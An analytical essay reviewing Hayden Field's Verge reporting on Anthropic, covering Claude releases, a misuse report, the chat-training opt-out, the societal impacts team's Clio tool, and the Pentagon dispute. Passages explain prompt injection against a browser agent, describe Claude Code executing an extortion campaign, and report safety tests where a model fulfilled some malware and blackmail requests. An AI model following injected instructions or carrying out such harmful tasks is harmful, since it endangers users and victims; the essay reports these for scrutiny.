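# Hayden Field's reporting on Anthropic at The Verge

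## Hayden Field, Anthropic and the coverage of 2025

Hayden Field is the senior AI reporter at The Verge, an American technology news site. She covers Anthropic, among other companies. Anthropic sells the Claude family of AI models and has a public image as a lab that puts preventing harm ahead of speed and profit, but it also competes with OpenAI and Google for customers. Field's stories since mid-2025 repeatedly touch on whether Anthropic acts on its safety claim while competing with them, though some offer much more evidence than others.

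### Field's beat and the forms of the coverage

Field came from CNBC, where she was the AI beat reporter. The Verge says her subjects there included the ouster of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, employee concerns at Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission's inquiries into large technology companies. *The Verge hires Field as senior AI reporter* (Roush, 2025) reports that she started at The Verge on June 2, 2025. The Verge assigned her to cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple, and how regulators respond to them.

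The Verge won a 2026 Online Journalism Award for AI reporting with "The Invisible Labor of AI", tying with Hearst Connecticut Media Group among medium-sized newsrooms. Aspen Digital (2026), a partner in the category, says the award recognizes entries from April 2025 to March 2026 that explain AI clearly and accurately. The Online News Association's winners list, *Congratulations to the Winners of the 2026 Online Journalism Awards* (McGregor, 2026), credits the newsroom and no individual reporter. The prize is therefore not evidence either way about Field's Anthropic stories.

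Her shortest items are posts of two or three sentences. A September 2025 post on a topic page of The Verge reports that Claude can now make spreadsheets and slide decks, and quotes Anthropic's blog. A post has room for one claim and perhaps one qualification, and its evidence is whatever source it links to, often the company itself. Her news stories take three or four minutes to read. They typically draw on a company document and sometimes an interview with an employee, so readers learn in detail what Anthropic claims but much less about whether it is true. Features allow a reporter to spend time with people and compare their accounts. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), her December 2025 profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team, is a 24-minute read.

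Field's byline appears on two 2025 podcast episodes, one with David Hershey of Anthropic about Claude and AI agents, and one with the safety expert Heidy Khlaaf about AI companies' military work. Field is also sometimes a guest on *Decoder*, the podcast hosted by The Verge's editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel. Patel introduced one such episode, *Who decides when AI is too dangerous?*, in June 2026 by saying that Field often comes on because "something has gone wrong in the world of AI". Podcasts like these are useful for explanation and opinion, but they are a poor place to check figures.

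Reporters other than Field wrote many of The Verge's Anthropic stories. On the site's topic page for late 2025, Robert Hart covered the company's plans for a stock market listing and its piracy settlement with authors, Dominic Preston covered Rishi Sunak's advisory job there, and Mia Sato covered the Claude-run vending machine that tried to order stun guns.

### Anthropic and its safety claim

Former OpenAI executives who had left over safety concerns founded Anthropic in 2021, Newsio (2025) reported. One of them, Dario Amodei, is chief executive. Anthropic's Claude is a large language model, a system that learns from enormous amounts of text to answer questions and write text and code. Consumers use it as a chatbot, programmers use a version named Claude Code, and businesses build it into their own products.

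Anthropic's legal name is Anthropic PBC, for public benefit corporation. Field explained the term in an August 2025 post on her Verge author page about Elon Musk's company xAI. She wrote that such corporations have social and environmental obligations besides their financial goals, and that the law requires them to report on how they are meeting those obligations. Anthropic's status therefore commits it to these obligations, but a company can give the status up with little publicity, as Field reported xAI had done at some point before May 2024.

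In its notice on model training, Anthropic describes its safety work as teaching Claude to follow a set of written principles (a method it calls Constitutional AI), stress-testing the model, and publishing research meant to make the whole field safer. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) added useful products and "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". A Fortune feature presented the same work as good for business, under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Businesses, too, want a model that follows instructions and whose outputs someone can explain. If that is right, some of Anthropic's safety research helps pay for itself, so it is only weak evidence that the company would sacrifice anything for safety. Cases where safety cost Anthropic money or delayed its work would be better evidence, but the 2025 coverage has few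 of them.

In June 2025, The Verge reported in *Anthropic launches new Claude service for military and intelligence use* that Anthropic had built models for American defense and intelligence agencies with looser guardrails than its public models. A public dispute with the Pentagon followed in 2026.

### Releases, misuse and user data

In the last week of August 2025, Anthropic began testing a browser extension that lets Claude operate Google Chrome. It limited the trial to 1,000 subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Field covered the trial in a three-sentence post. She first quoted Anthropic's argument that browser-using AI is "inevitable" because so much work happens in browsers, and that Claude becomes far more useful once it can see a page, click buttons and fill in forms.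 She then wrote that an agent acting on a person's behalf "also introduces substantial risks", and that Anthropic gave these risks as its reason for running only a pilot.

Field named no rival and had no space to say what the risks were. The main one is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Two days earlier, the software developer Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, had predicted that nobody could build such an extension safely, yet he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to security. Field thus followed the company's own presentation when she paired benefit with danger. She did not examine the word "inevitable", which is a pity, since the argument depends on it: if browser agents are coming anyway, a careful company may as well build one. Anthropic did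 hold back for a while. It made the extension generally available in 2026, and its *Claude in Chrome is generally available* cited improved defenses against prompt injection as the reason.

A day after the trial began, Anthropic published a report on criminals who use Claude. *'Vibe-hacking' is now a top AI threat* (Field, 2025) covers the report and takes its headline from the lead case, in which a cybercrime ring used Claude Code to extort at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminals had Claude write the extortion demands, estimated what the stolen data would sell for on the dark web, and asked for ransoms of more than $500,000. In another case, North Korean workers used Claude to pass technical interviews at large American companies and then to do the jobs, and their wages went to the country's weapons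 program. A Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users offered Claude as a writer of emotionally intelligent messages, apparently for romance scams.

Field also interviewed Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team. He told her that Claude had been "executing the operation end-to-end" in the extortion case and that one person with such tools could now do what once took a team. Field herself judged the cases to be further evidence that AI companies "often can't keep up with the societal risks" of what they release. She named no competitor, but she reported Anthropic's view that the same abuse probably occurs with every leading model.

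All the facts in the story come from Anthropic. Field quoted no victim, police force or independent security researcher, and she relied on Klein to confirm that the company had banned the accounts, built new detection tools and informed the authorities. Anthropic's account is good evidence that the abuse happened, because a company has little reason to invent crimes committed with its own product. It is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards work. Anthropic called them "generally effective", but it can count only the criminals it caught. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described disrupting further operations over the previous six months, some by suspected state-sponsored groups.

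The next day, Field (2025) reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that the company would begin training its models on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out. If they didn't opt out, Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years. The change applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans but not to business, education or government customers, and users had until September 28 to choose.

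Field added her own close look at the pop-up, which had a large black "Accept" button and, in smaller print underneath, a switch for the training permission that Anthropic had set to "On" in advance. She wrote that many users would presumably press the button without touching the switch. She also warned that users who changed their minds later could protect only future data, because they couldn't withdraw data a model had already been trained on. She gave no figures to support her guess about hurried users, but any Claude user could see the design, which makes her criticism of the pop-up the best supported in her 2025 news stories.

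She did leave out how the change altered Anthropic's standing among its rivals. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) pointed out that the company had until then set itself apart by not training on such chats. Afterwards it looked like everyone else. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* cites a study of privacy policies in which six leading American AI companies all fed user inputs back into their models. A reader who wanted to know what competition does to a safety-first lab would have found that comparison useful. (Privacy and the prevention of catastrophe are separate matters, of course, and a company could be lax on one and strict on the other.)

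A month later, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (Field, 2025) framed the new model entirely in terms of competition. It described the model as a significant step in the company's "battle to corner the market" on AI coding and AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and named OpenAI and Google as rivals. Anthropic said the model had run for 30 hours without help and written about 11,000 lines of code for a workplace chat app. Its Opus 4 model had run for seven hours in May. Field also interviewed two Anthropic product managers, Dianne Penn, who used the model to search for job candidates, and Scott White, who rated it at "chief-of-staff level".

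The story doesn't mention any safety risks, although a model that works unsupervised for more than a day raises some obvious ones. The evidence is also thin. The 30-hour run, the praise from an early customer and the claim that the model was three times as good at using a computer as Anthropic's technology of the previous October all came from the company or through it. Field did report that neither manager had yet tried vibe-coding, which means building software by describing it in ordinary language, with the model they were promoting. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reports on its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that the model ranked second of 142 on the group's general index at release. That doesn't refute Anthropic's boast, which was about agents, coding and computer use, but it shows that the model wasn't first overall by this measure. The page now ranks it 77th, which suggests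 how quickly Anthropic had to improve its models to keep up.

By November, Field was covering competition between AI companies and the risks of their models in the same article. *Anthropic's new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* (Field, 2025) covered the release of Claude Opus 4.5, days after Google released Gemini 3 and OpenAI released an updated coding model. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.5 outperformed Gemini 3 in some kinds of coding. Field noted that the model was too new to be ranked on LMArena, a popular site where the public compares AI systems, and then discussed the system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests.

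Field found mixed results in the safety tests of Opus 4.5. The model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. In Claude Code, it refused only about 78 percent of requests for malware, tools for knocking websites offline or software for secretly monitoring people. When it had control of a computer, it refused just over 88 percent of harmful requests, which included collecting the usernames of people discussing gambling addiction on a forum for a targeted marketing campaign, and drafting a blackmail email demanding $500 in Bitcoin. Anthropic also said the model was harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, but Field noted the company's admission that many attacks still get through.

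These numbers, too, are Anthropic's. Field didn't say how many requests the two weaker results were based on or give equivalent scores for Google or OpenAI, so readers can't tell whether 78 percent is poor or ordinary for the industry. The method is still sound, because the company volunteered the unflattering figures in a technical document and Field reported them in a story that people would read. System cards can also contain errors. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic corrected its description of which puzzles from a well-known reasoning test it had used in training.

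### Anthropic's politics in 2025

In September, Field reported on Anthropic's clearest policy choice of the year, its endorsement of California's SB 53. The bill required leading AI developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage "catastrophic risks" and gave whistleblowers some protection. Field noted that the endorsement followed weeks of negotiation with the industry over the details. The bill became law and binds Anthropic and its competitors.

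Anthropic had already opposed a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, including in opinion articles, according to CNBC. Its troubles with Washington became public in October, when Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs its policy work, published a short essay arguing that too many people pretend AI cannot threaten humanity. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quoted his accusation that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" hurting startups.

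Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks theorized that Anthropic talks up danger to get laws that small competitors can't afford to obey. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the fear was genuine, based on long experience with corporate spin. But people can sincerely believe in a rule and still profit from it, so the content of SB 53 is better evidence. Its main duties fall on leading developers, which makes it an odd way to hold back startups, though Anthropic may have given up little by accepting duties it had helped to negotiate.

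Amodei answered on October 21 with a conciliatory statement. According to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), he said Anthropic agreed with the Trump administration on key areas of AI policy, praised remarks by Vice President JD Vance, and called for a national standard. That call is consistent with the company's stand against the moratorium, because one can want a single federal rule and still object to suspending state rules before it exists. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* was harsher, describing the statement as reassurance to an administration that had accused the company of political bias.

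Three weeks later Anthropic published an automated test of that, which scored how well a chatbot engages with opposing political views and how often it declines to answer. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported scores of 95 percent for two Claude models, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, so an account that omits them makes Claude look like the leader. Anthropic designed the test and graded its own models, which is a reason for caution, but it published results that put two competitors slightly ahead.

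## The December 2025 profile of Anthropic's societal impacts team

Most of Field's 2025 stories about Anthropic drew on a company announcement and an interview or two. For *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, published on December 2, Field visited Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and quoted six people from its societal impacts team, which studies how AI affects people and society. One of them, Alex Tamkin, had moved to another team by the time the story ran. The team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000, which investors then valued at around $350 billion. Field wanted to know whether such a small group could publish findings that made its employer look bad, and whether executives who need to turn a profit would listen.

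### The team and its work

Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, was research director at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI when OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. According to Field, he imagined five more years of progress at that pace and decided he couldn't just watch. His friend Jack Clark had just joined Anthropic and hired him to make sure AI "interacts positively with people". Ganguli worked alone at first. Esin Durmus joined him in February 2023, a month before Claude's launch, and first studied how chatbots can give opinions that don't fairly represent views around the world.

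Field reported that safety teams at other AI companies mostly deal with direct harms such as scams and bioweapons, and that none of Anthropic's big competitors had a direct equivalent of Ganguli's group. Ganguli described his job as finding "inconvenient truths", meaning facts about AI that companies have reasons not to publish, and sharing them with Anthropic's leaders and the public.

Saffron Huang came to the team through an experiment in public rule-making. In March 2023 she and her co-founder at the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that wants the public to have a say in how AI is governed, approached Anthropic about working together. They had about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans deliberate and set rules for a chatbot's behavior. Anthropic compared these with its own written principles for Claude and made some changes. Field didn't say which changes, so readers can't tell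 how much influence the public had.

The team also started the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude across US states and countries and what that could mean for the economy. Amodei once messaged Ganguli to suggest studying AI's economic effects, unaware that the team was already discussing how to do it. Field used the anecdote to show that Ganguli's direct communication with leadership didn't always work well.

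For the index's January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized conversations from November 2025, including how complex each task was and whether Claude succeeded at it. Anthropic counted more than 3,000 work tasks, but the ten most common, many of them in coding, made up 24 percent of the sampled conversations. In just over half of the chats on Claude's consumer site, people were learning, getting feedback or working on a task with Claude. Customers who connect their own software to Claude mostly had it do the task by itself.

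### How Clio works

Much of this research depends on Clio, Anthropic's tool for grouping conversations by topic so that staff can study how people use Claude without reading individual chats. Ganguli told Field that a company could have "a ton of insight by having no privacy", or a lot of privacy and little insight, and that the team had looked for a balance. Field compared Clio to Google Trends. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the technical details.

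Clio starts with a sample of conversations and collects the same kinds of information about each one. Ordinary code handles the simple kinds, such as the number of messages, and Claude produces the others, such as a short description of what the user wanted. Clio then converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm sorts the embeddings into groups. It picks a center for each group, assigns every embedding to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

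Claude next reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary for it. A large sample can produce thousands of groups, so Clio files them under broader headings. For example, a group about writing a dark comedy would go under writing help. Staff can then browse the groups on a map and color them by size, growth or other attributes.

Clio tries to remove private information at four points. It instructs Claude to leave this information out when describing a conversation, and again when summarizing a group of conversations. It discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model reads the summaries and deletes any group that still reveals something private. Private information includes details that could identify an individual, a small business or a village of 100 people.

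Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that none of this mathematically guarantees privacy, so they relied on tests. An audit of 5,000 conversations found no groups with private data in the final output. They also made up almost 20,000 chats on known topics, and Clio sorted 94 percent into the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by other researchers, is about extracting private information from the output of systems like Clio. In 2026 Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of Clio results. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), they could not identify any users but did link one group to a popular open-source project.

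Field left out an important exception. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts. Anthropic has good reason to do this, because it can't ban an account it can't identify. But the comparison with Google Trends doesn't fit this use of Clio, which produced the finding Field stressed most.

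### What Anthropic's safety filters had missed

Field's main example of an inconvenient truth is that people were using Claude to write "explicit pornographic stories with graphic sexual content" and a network of bots was using the free version to produce spam designed to rank well in search engines. She wrote that Anthropic's safety classifiers, the automated filters for harmful conversations, hadn't flagged either use.

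The paper is more qualified. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent of conversations in a group of requests for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also raised false alarms, for example over résumé advice and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. A missed flag doesn't prove that Claude wrote what the user wanted, since the model may have refused.

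The spam network, by contrast, escaped detection because each request for search keywords was allowed under Anthropic's usage policy, its rules for what customers may do with Claude. The abuse became visible only when Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts.

Anthropic removed the spam accounts. Miles McCain, who built the version of Clio used in the paper, told Field that after publication the tool became an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". Field added that the company stepped up its detection of coordinated misuse "at the individual conversation level", which seems to be a slip, because the paper's point was that such misuse is invisible at that level. She gave no later figures for how much the classifiers miss, so readers can't judge how well the fix worked.

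This inconvenient truth is also fairly mild. Spam and pornography are embarrassing, but every large internet company has to deal with them, and Anthropic could report the problem together with its response. A finding that Claude harmed ordinary paying customers would be a harder test of the team's freedom.

### Evidence for and against independence

Ganguli told Field that he had "never felt not supported" by the leadership in four years, and his colleagues said they had seen no tangible reason to worry so far. When he recruited Huang and Kunal Handa, they were considering graduate school at MIT and thought academics might be freer to publish, but he reassured them. These accounts all come from Anthropic staff, who work in an industry where Field reported salaries of hundreds of thousands of dollars and stock options potentially worth millions. Anthropic's press officers stayed with her throughout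 the visit.

The Clio paper is better evidence than the interviews because anyone can read it. Its authors include Clark and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, so senior people put their names to a list of the company's failures. That supports Ganguli's account, but it also means that people the research might embarrass helped write it, so it was not fully independent.

Field asked to see where the team works. Anthropic refused, and also turned down her request for a photograph with the screens redacted. She used the episode to remind readers that the team's work needs the company's approval, and that she had to take Huang's word even for the tungsten cube on Huang's desk. The refusal illustrates the company's control well, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic censors its researchers, since a company with trade secrets would keep visitors away from its desks anyway.

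The team members' comments about products are more revealing, partly because they weren't flattering. Most of them wanted Anthropic to use their research more, both to improve its models and to change products such as Claude Code. Ganguli and Kaplan met monthly and often discussed how to do this. Executives can easily tolerate critical research if they don't have to change anything because of it, so the profile gives more reason for doubt on Field's question of whether they will listen than on her question about publishing.

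Field quoted nobody by name from outside the company. A former employee could have said whether Anthropic ever delayed or softened a paper. The civil society groups that advised on Clio could have told her which of their objections Anthropic accepted, and Huang's co-founder could have described what happened to the public's rules. Field did express some skepticism herself, writing that plenty of tech companies love transparency "until it's bad for business" and that an unwelcome report could upset Anthropic's already delicate relations with the Trump administration.

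Two days later, she took the commercial question further on Patel's podcast, Decoder, in the episode *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything* (2025). In her view, Anthropic's concern for safety is both sincere and good for business. The founders' break with OpenAI points to sincerity, but companies and governments also prefer a supplier that looks responsible, and they bring in more money than consumers do. A team like Ganguli's may also help head off regulation by showing that the industry can police itself. On this account, the team is fairly secure as long as its findings add to Anthropic's reputation.

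Patel was gloomier in his written introduction, The Verge's *Anthropic’s quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. He compared the team with the groups at Meta that moderated content and studied harm. He wrote that Meta funded those groups for a while, but then their resources seemed to disappear without the research having changed Meta's products much.

In late January, The Atlantic published *Anthropic Is at War With Itself* (Wong, 2026), which covered the company as a whole. In the magazine's summary, Anthropic "can't quite bring itself to slow down" despite its warnings about AI. This is a more serious charge than Field's, because a lab could let nine people publish whatever they liked and still build dangerous systems too fast.

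### From conversations to people

The team pointed out that Clio analyzes only conversations, so it can't show what people do afterwards. If someone asks Claude whether to leave a partner, for example, the transcript won't show whether they took the advice. McCain told Field that the team was "left to sort of guess" at the actual impact on society, and that this made some of the most important problems hard to study.

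Ganguli's answer was to combine usage data with surveys and interviews. He said that over the following six months the team would prioritize how people use Claude for emotional support, friendship and advice on subjective matters, including how to vote. Field connected this plan with "AI psychosis", a loose term for cases in which a chatbot draws a user into delusion. Some users believe that a romantic partner is trapped inside the chatbot, and others that they have discovered secrets of the universe. She called such delusions "a main driver behind some teen suicides" but named no case or study to support the claim.

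Claude began conducting the interviews that same month. The Verge's *Anthropic will start using AI to interview its users* described a one-week pilot of conversations lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part, according to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. In *AI Use*, a report for heise online, Kirchner pointed out that asking only AI users favors the advantages over the disadvantages. A larger sample doesn't correct this bias, because it still leaves out people who tried Claude, disliked it and stopped using it.

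In January 2026 Anthropic published a study of 1.5 million conversations, looking for signs that Claude had undermined users' own judgment about their beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) lists the study under the alignment team, not Ganguli's. The potential for this kind of harm appeared to be increasing, which was certainly an inconvenient finding. The Decoder, a news site unrelated to the podcast, reported that the affected users at first rated the conversations positively. If so, a company that relied on customer satisfaction would miss the problem.

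The societal impacts team published a study of users' wellbeing on December 2, 2026, a year to the day after Field's profile. Ganguli, Huang and Handa co-wrote it. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* that the researchers surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March and 624 of them again in September, and matched the answers with usage data. In its summary, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) emphasizes that how people approached AI tended to be more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

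That result is favorable to a company that sells AI use. *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, details a less favorable one. Of the four aspects of wellbeing in the study, only people's sense of their own capability changed significantly over the six months, falling from 4.21 to 4.12. Among users aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27, three times the average, and a quarter of them reported that some of their skills had declined, compared with 7 percent of users aged 45 and over. Because all the participants used Claude, the study can't show that Claude caused the fall.

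An experiment can get closer to causes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. The fourteen-day group became less lonely than the other group and spent more time with people in person. Most participants mainly used AI for productivity, not company, and some explained that without it they had asked other people for help. Transcripts couldn't have revealed this, because the effect came from human conversations that AI use had replaced. The study was of ChatGPT users, but nothing about the explanation is specific to ChatGPT.

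### Inside the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic merged the societal impacts team, its economic researchers and the red team that stress-tests its models into a new internal think tank, the Anthropic Institute, under Clark. Field reported in *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight* that it started with about 30 people and that Clark expected the number to double every year. The 30 included all three teams and some new hires, so the figure doesn't show how much Ganguli's team of nine had grown. The economists have since taken over the Economic Index, according to Anthropic's *Economics* page. In September 2026 their head, Peter McCrory, described his team's work as partly an effort to weigh the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring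 Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

Field asked Clark her question from December about what would happen when the research made Anthropic look bad. He answered that the co-founders shared similar values about disclosure, and that he and Amodei had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency. He also said that Anthropic had always seen its spending on safety as "not a cost center but a profit center", because trust wins customers. This is the business argument from the podcast, now made by a co-founder, and it doesn't cover findings that would lose Anthropic customers. Clark acknowledged that the Institute had no fixed share of the company's computing power, which Anthropic allocates week by week based on what seems most important. He didn't expect conflicts, but a research group that has to compete with products for computing power has some reason to stay useful.

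In its May research agenda, Anthropic (2026) did at least promise that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes" and that its work would increasingly inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose mission is to keep the company acting for humanity's long-term benefit. The team's page, Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, now says the team turns findings into product improvements and changes to Claude's behavior, which is what its members told Field they wanted. These statements are general, though, and a list of specific decisions the research had changed would be more convincing.

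So far, Field's worry that the team's freedom "may not last forever" has not come true when it comes to publishing. The team survived the reorganization and kept its leader, and Anthropic's *Research* page listed 30 posts from the team at the start of December 2026. The team has also let outsiders use Clio, which Anthropic has renamed Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, research groups from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organization METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. (This was separate from the embedded evaluators whom Anthropic later admitted.) Their contracts allowed them to publish inconvenient results. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep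 such tasks for themselves.

The pilot had limits. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted, and the societal impacts team had the final say on what data they received. The team edited or removed less than 5 percent of the groups in each study, mostly to avoid explaining how users had got around safeguards. It also dropped one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had produced misleading results. Those reasons are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed them, but outsiders still cannot know whether the company has ever stopped its own staff from publishing a study.

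## Claude's commercial success and the Pentagon dispute, January to May 2026

While Ganguli's team studied how people used Claude, Anthropic was gaining users and fighting with the Pentagon, its most powerful customer. Field covered both the growth and the dispute. The dispute is much better evidence of the company's priorities than most of the 2025 stories, because this time Anthropic's limits on Claude put a $200 million contract at risk.

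### Competition with OpenAI and Google

In February 2026 Field wrote a feature on the popularity of Claude Code and the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether the success would last. Leading models rarely stay ahead for long. By April, when Field (2026) posted about a new Anthropic design tool, the company's newest model was already Opus 4.7.

That month Field also reported on an internal OpenAI memo about beating Anthropic and other competitors. In the memo Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, called the market "as competitive as I have ever seen it". The memo is better evidence than a press release because Dresser had no reason to flatter Anthropic to her colleagues, though as head of sales she did have a reason to make the competition sound urgent. The quotation shows that OpenAI felt pressure, but it doesn't show who was winning.

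Anthropic also cooperates with its rivals. In December 2025 Field reported that it was donating the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data, to a new foundation. Anthropic had set up the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with support from Google, Microsoft and others. The donation also benefits Anthropic, because a connection standard becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and every tool that supports it makes Claude more useful.

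Google's Gemini competes with Claude, but Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it gains from Claude's success even when it loses a customer to Claude. A story that presents the two companies only as rivals leaves out this shared interest.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

Field and two colleagues covered the Pentagon dispute. Tina Nguyen, who writes The Verge's newsletter on Washington and technology, worked with Field on *Inside Anthropic's existential negotiations with the Pentagon*, published on February 24. Robert Hart later covered an attempt to revive the talks.

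The joint story explains how the dispute began. Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, signed in July 2025, included the company's usage policy. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to add "any lawful use" to all contracts for AI services within 180 days. The new terms would no longer let Anthropic forbid lawful uses, and the government would usually be the first to interpret the law.

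Anthropic refused to give up two limits, which became known as its red lines: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no lethal weapons that operate without human oversight. An unnamed source told the reporters that surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI, and that AI wasn't yet ready for fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was threatening to have Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk, according to two people familiar with the negotiations. The government usually reserves that label for threats to national security, such as malicious foreign influence.

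Anthropic had some leverage because Claude was the only leading model running on the Pentagon's fully classified networks. But the night before Hegseth was due to meet Amodei, the Pentagon confirmed that it had signed an agreement to use xAI's Grok in classified systems.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, argued in the story that the red lines matched the Pentagon's own rules. One directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The match is weaker than it seems, because the Pentagon decides how much judgment is "appropriate" and can rewrite its own directives, whereas it would need Anthropic's agreement to change a contract.

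The joint story was less reliable on the likely damage. It warned that any company that had military work, or hoped to get some, would have to drop Claude. It also quoted Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, who thought the ban was more likely to cover only work done for the Pentagon. When the formal letter came in March, Amodei interpreted it that way too. Another article listed on The Verge's running page on the dispute (2026) warned that Anthropic could lose "hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts", which is hard to reconcile with a Pentagon contract worth $200 million.

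Field reported the refusal on her own in *Anthropic refuses Pentagon's new terms* (Field, 2026), on February 26, less than 24 hours before Hegseth's deadline. The story is short and mostly quotes Amodei's public statement, including his line that "we cannot in good conscience accede to their request". No better source exists for the fact of the refusal. Field also pointed out that Amodei had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons in the future and had called partly autonomous ones vital to defending democracy.

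Field was less careful with Amodei's claim that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". A week earlier, Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported the Pentagon's claim that an Anthropic executive raised concerns after the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which the military used Claude. Anthropic denied it. Field's joint story had mentioned the raid, but her report on the refusal gave only Amodei's version.

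The coverage is also unclear about whether Google accepted the Pentagon's new terms. The joint story reported that Google, OpenAI and xAI had all renegotiated their contracts to fit Hegseth's order, but that story and Field's February 26 report both named only OpenAI and xAI as having reportedly accepted the terms.

On Friday, February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and nearly two hours later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The military could not stop using Claude immediately. The Verge, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the military used the model for intelligence assessments and target identification in the strikes on Iran that began the next day.

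### OpenAI's replacement deal

That Friday evening, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. He said it included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and "human responsibility for the use of force". This was puzzling, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on what sounded like the same limits.

Field's explanation, in *How OpenAI caved to the Pentagon on AI surveillance* (Field, 2026), was that the Pentagon hadn't conceded anything. Her main source, described only as familiar with the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies, said every part of OpenAI's terms depended on whether a use was technically legal. OpenAI's contract required intelligence work to comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Executive Order 12333 and other existing rules. But Field wrote that after the September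 11 attacks, intelligence agencies had run mass surveillance programs that they considered legal under those rules. The programs that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 included the daily collection of Verizon customers' phone records.

She then gave examples of what the contract still seemed to permit. The Pentagon could buy location data in bulk from commercial brokers and use OpenAI's models to map people's routines. It could also combine voter records, social media posts and surveillance footage into profiles of many citizens. Each piece of information might be legal to obtain, but the intrusion would come from an AI system combining it all cheaply for millions of people.

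The limit on weapons had a similar gap. The contract barred OpenAI's technology from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control", so the clause added no requirement of its own. Field also compared Altman's phrase "human responsibility" with the "proper oversight" Anthropic had asked for. A commander can be held responsible for a strike without having reviewed it beforehand.

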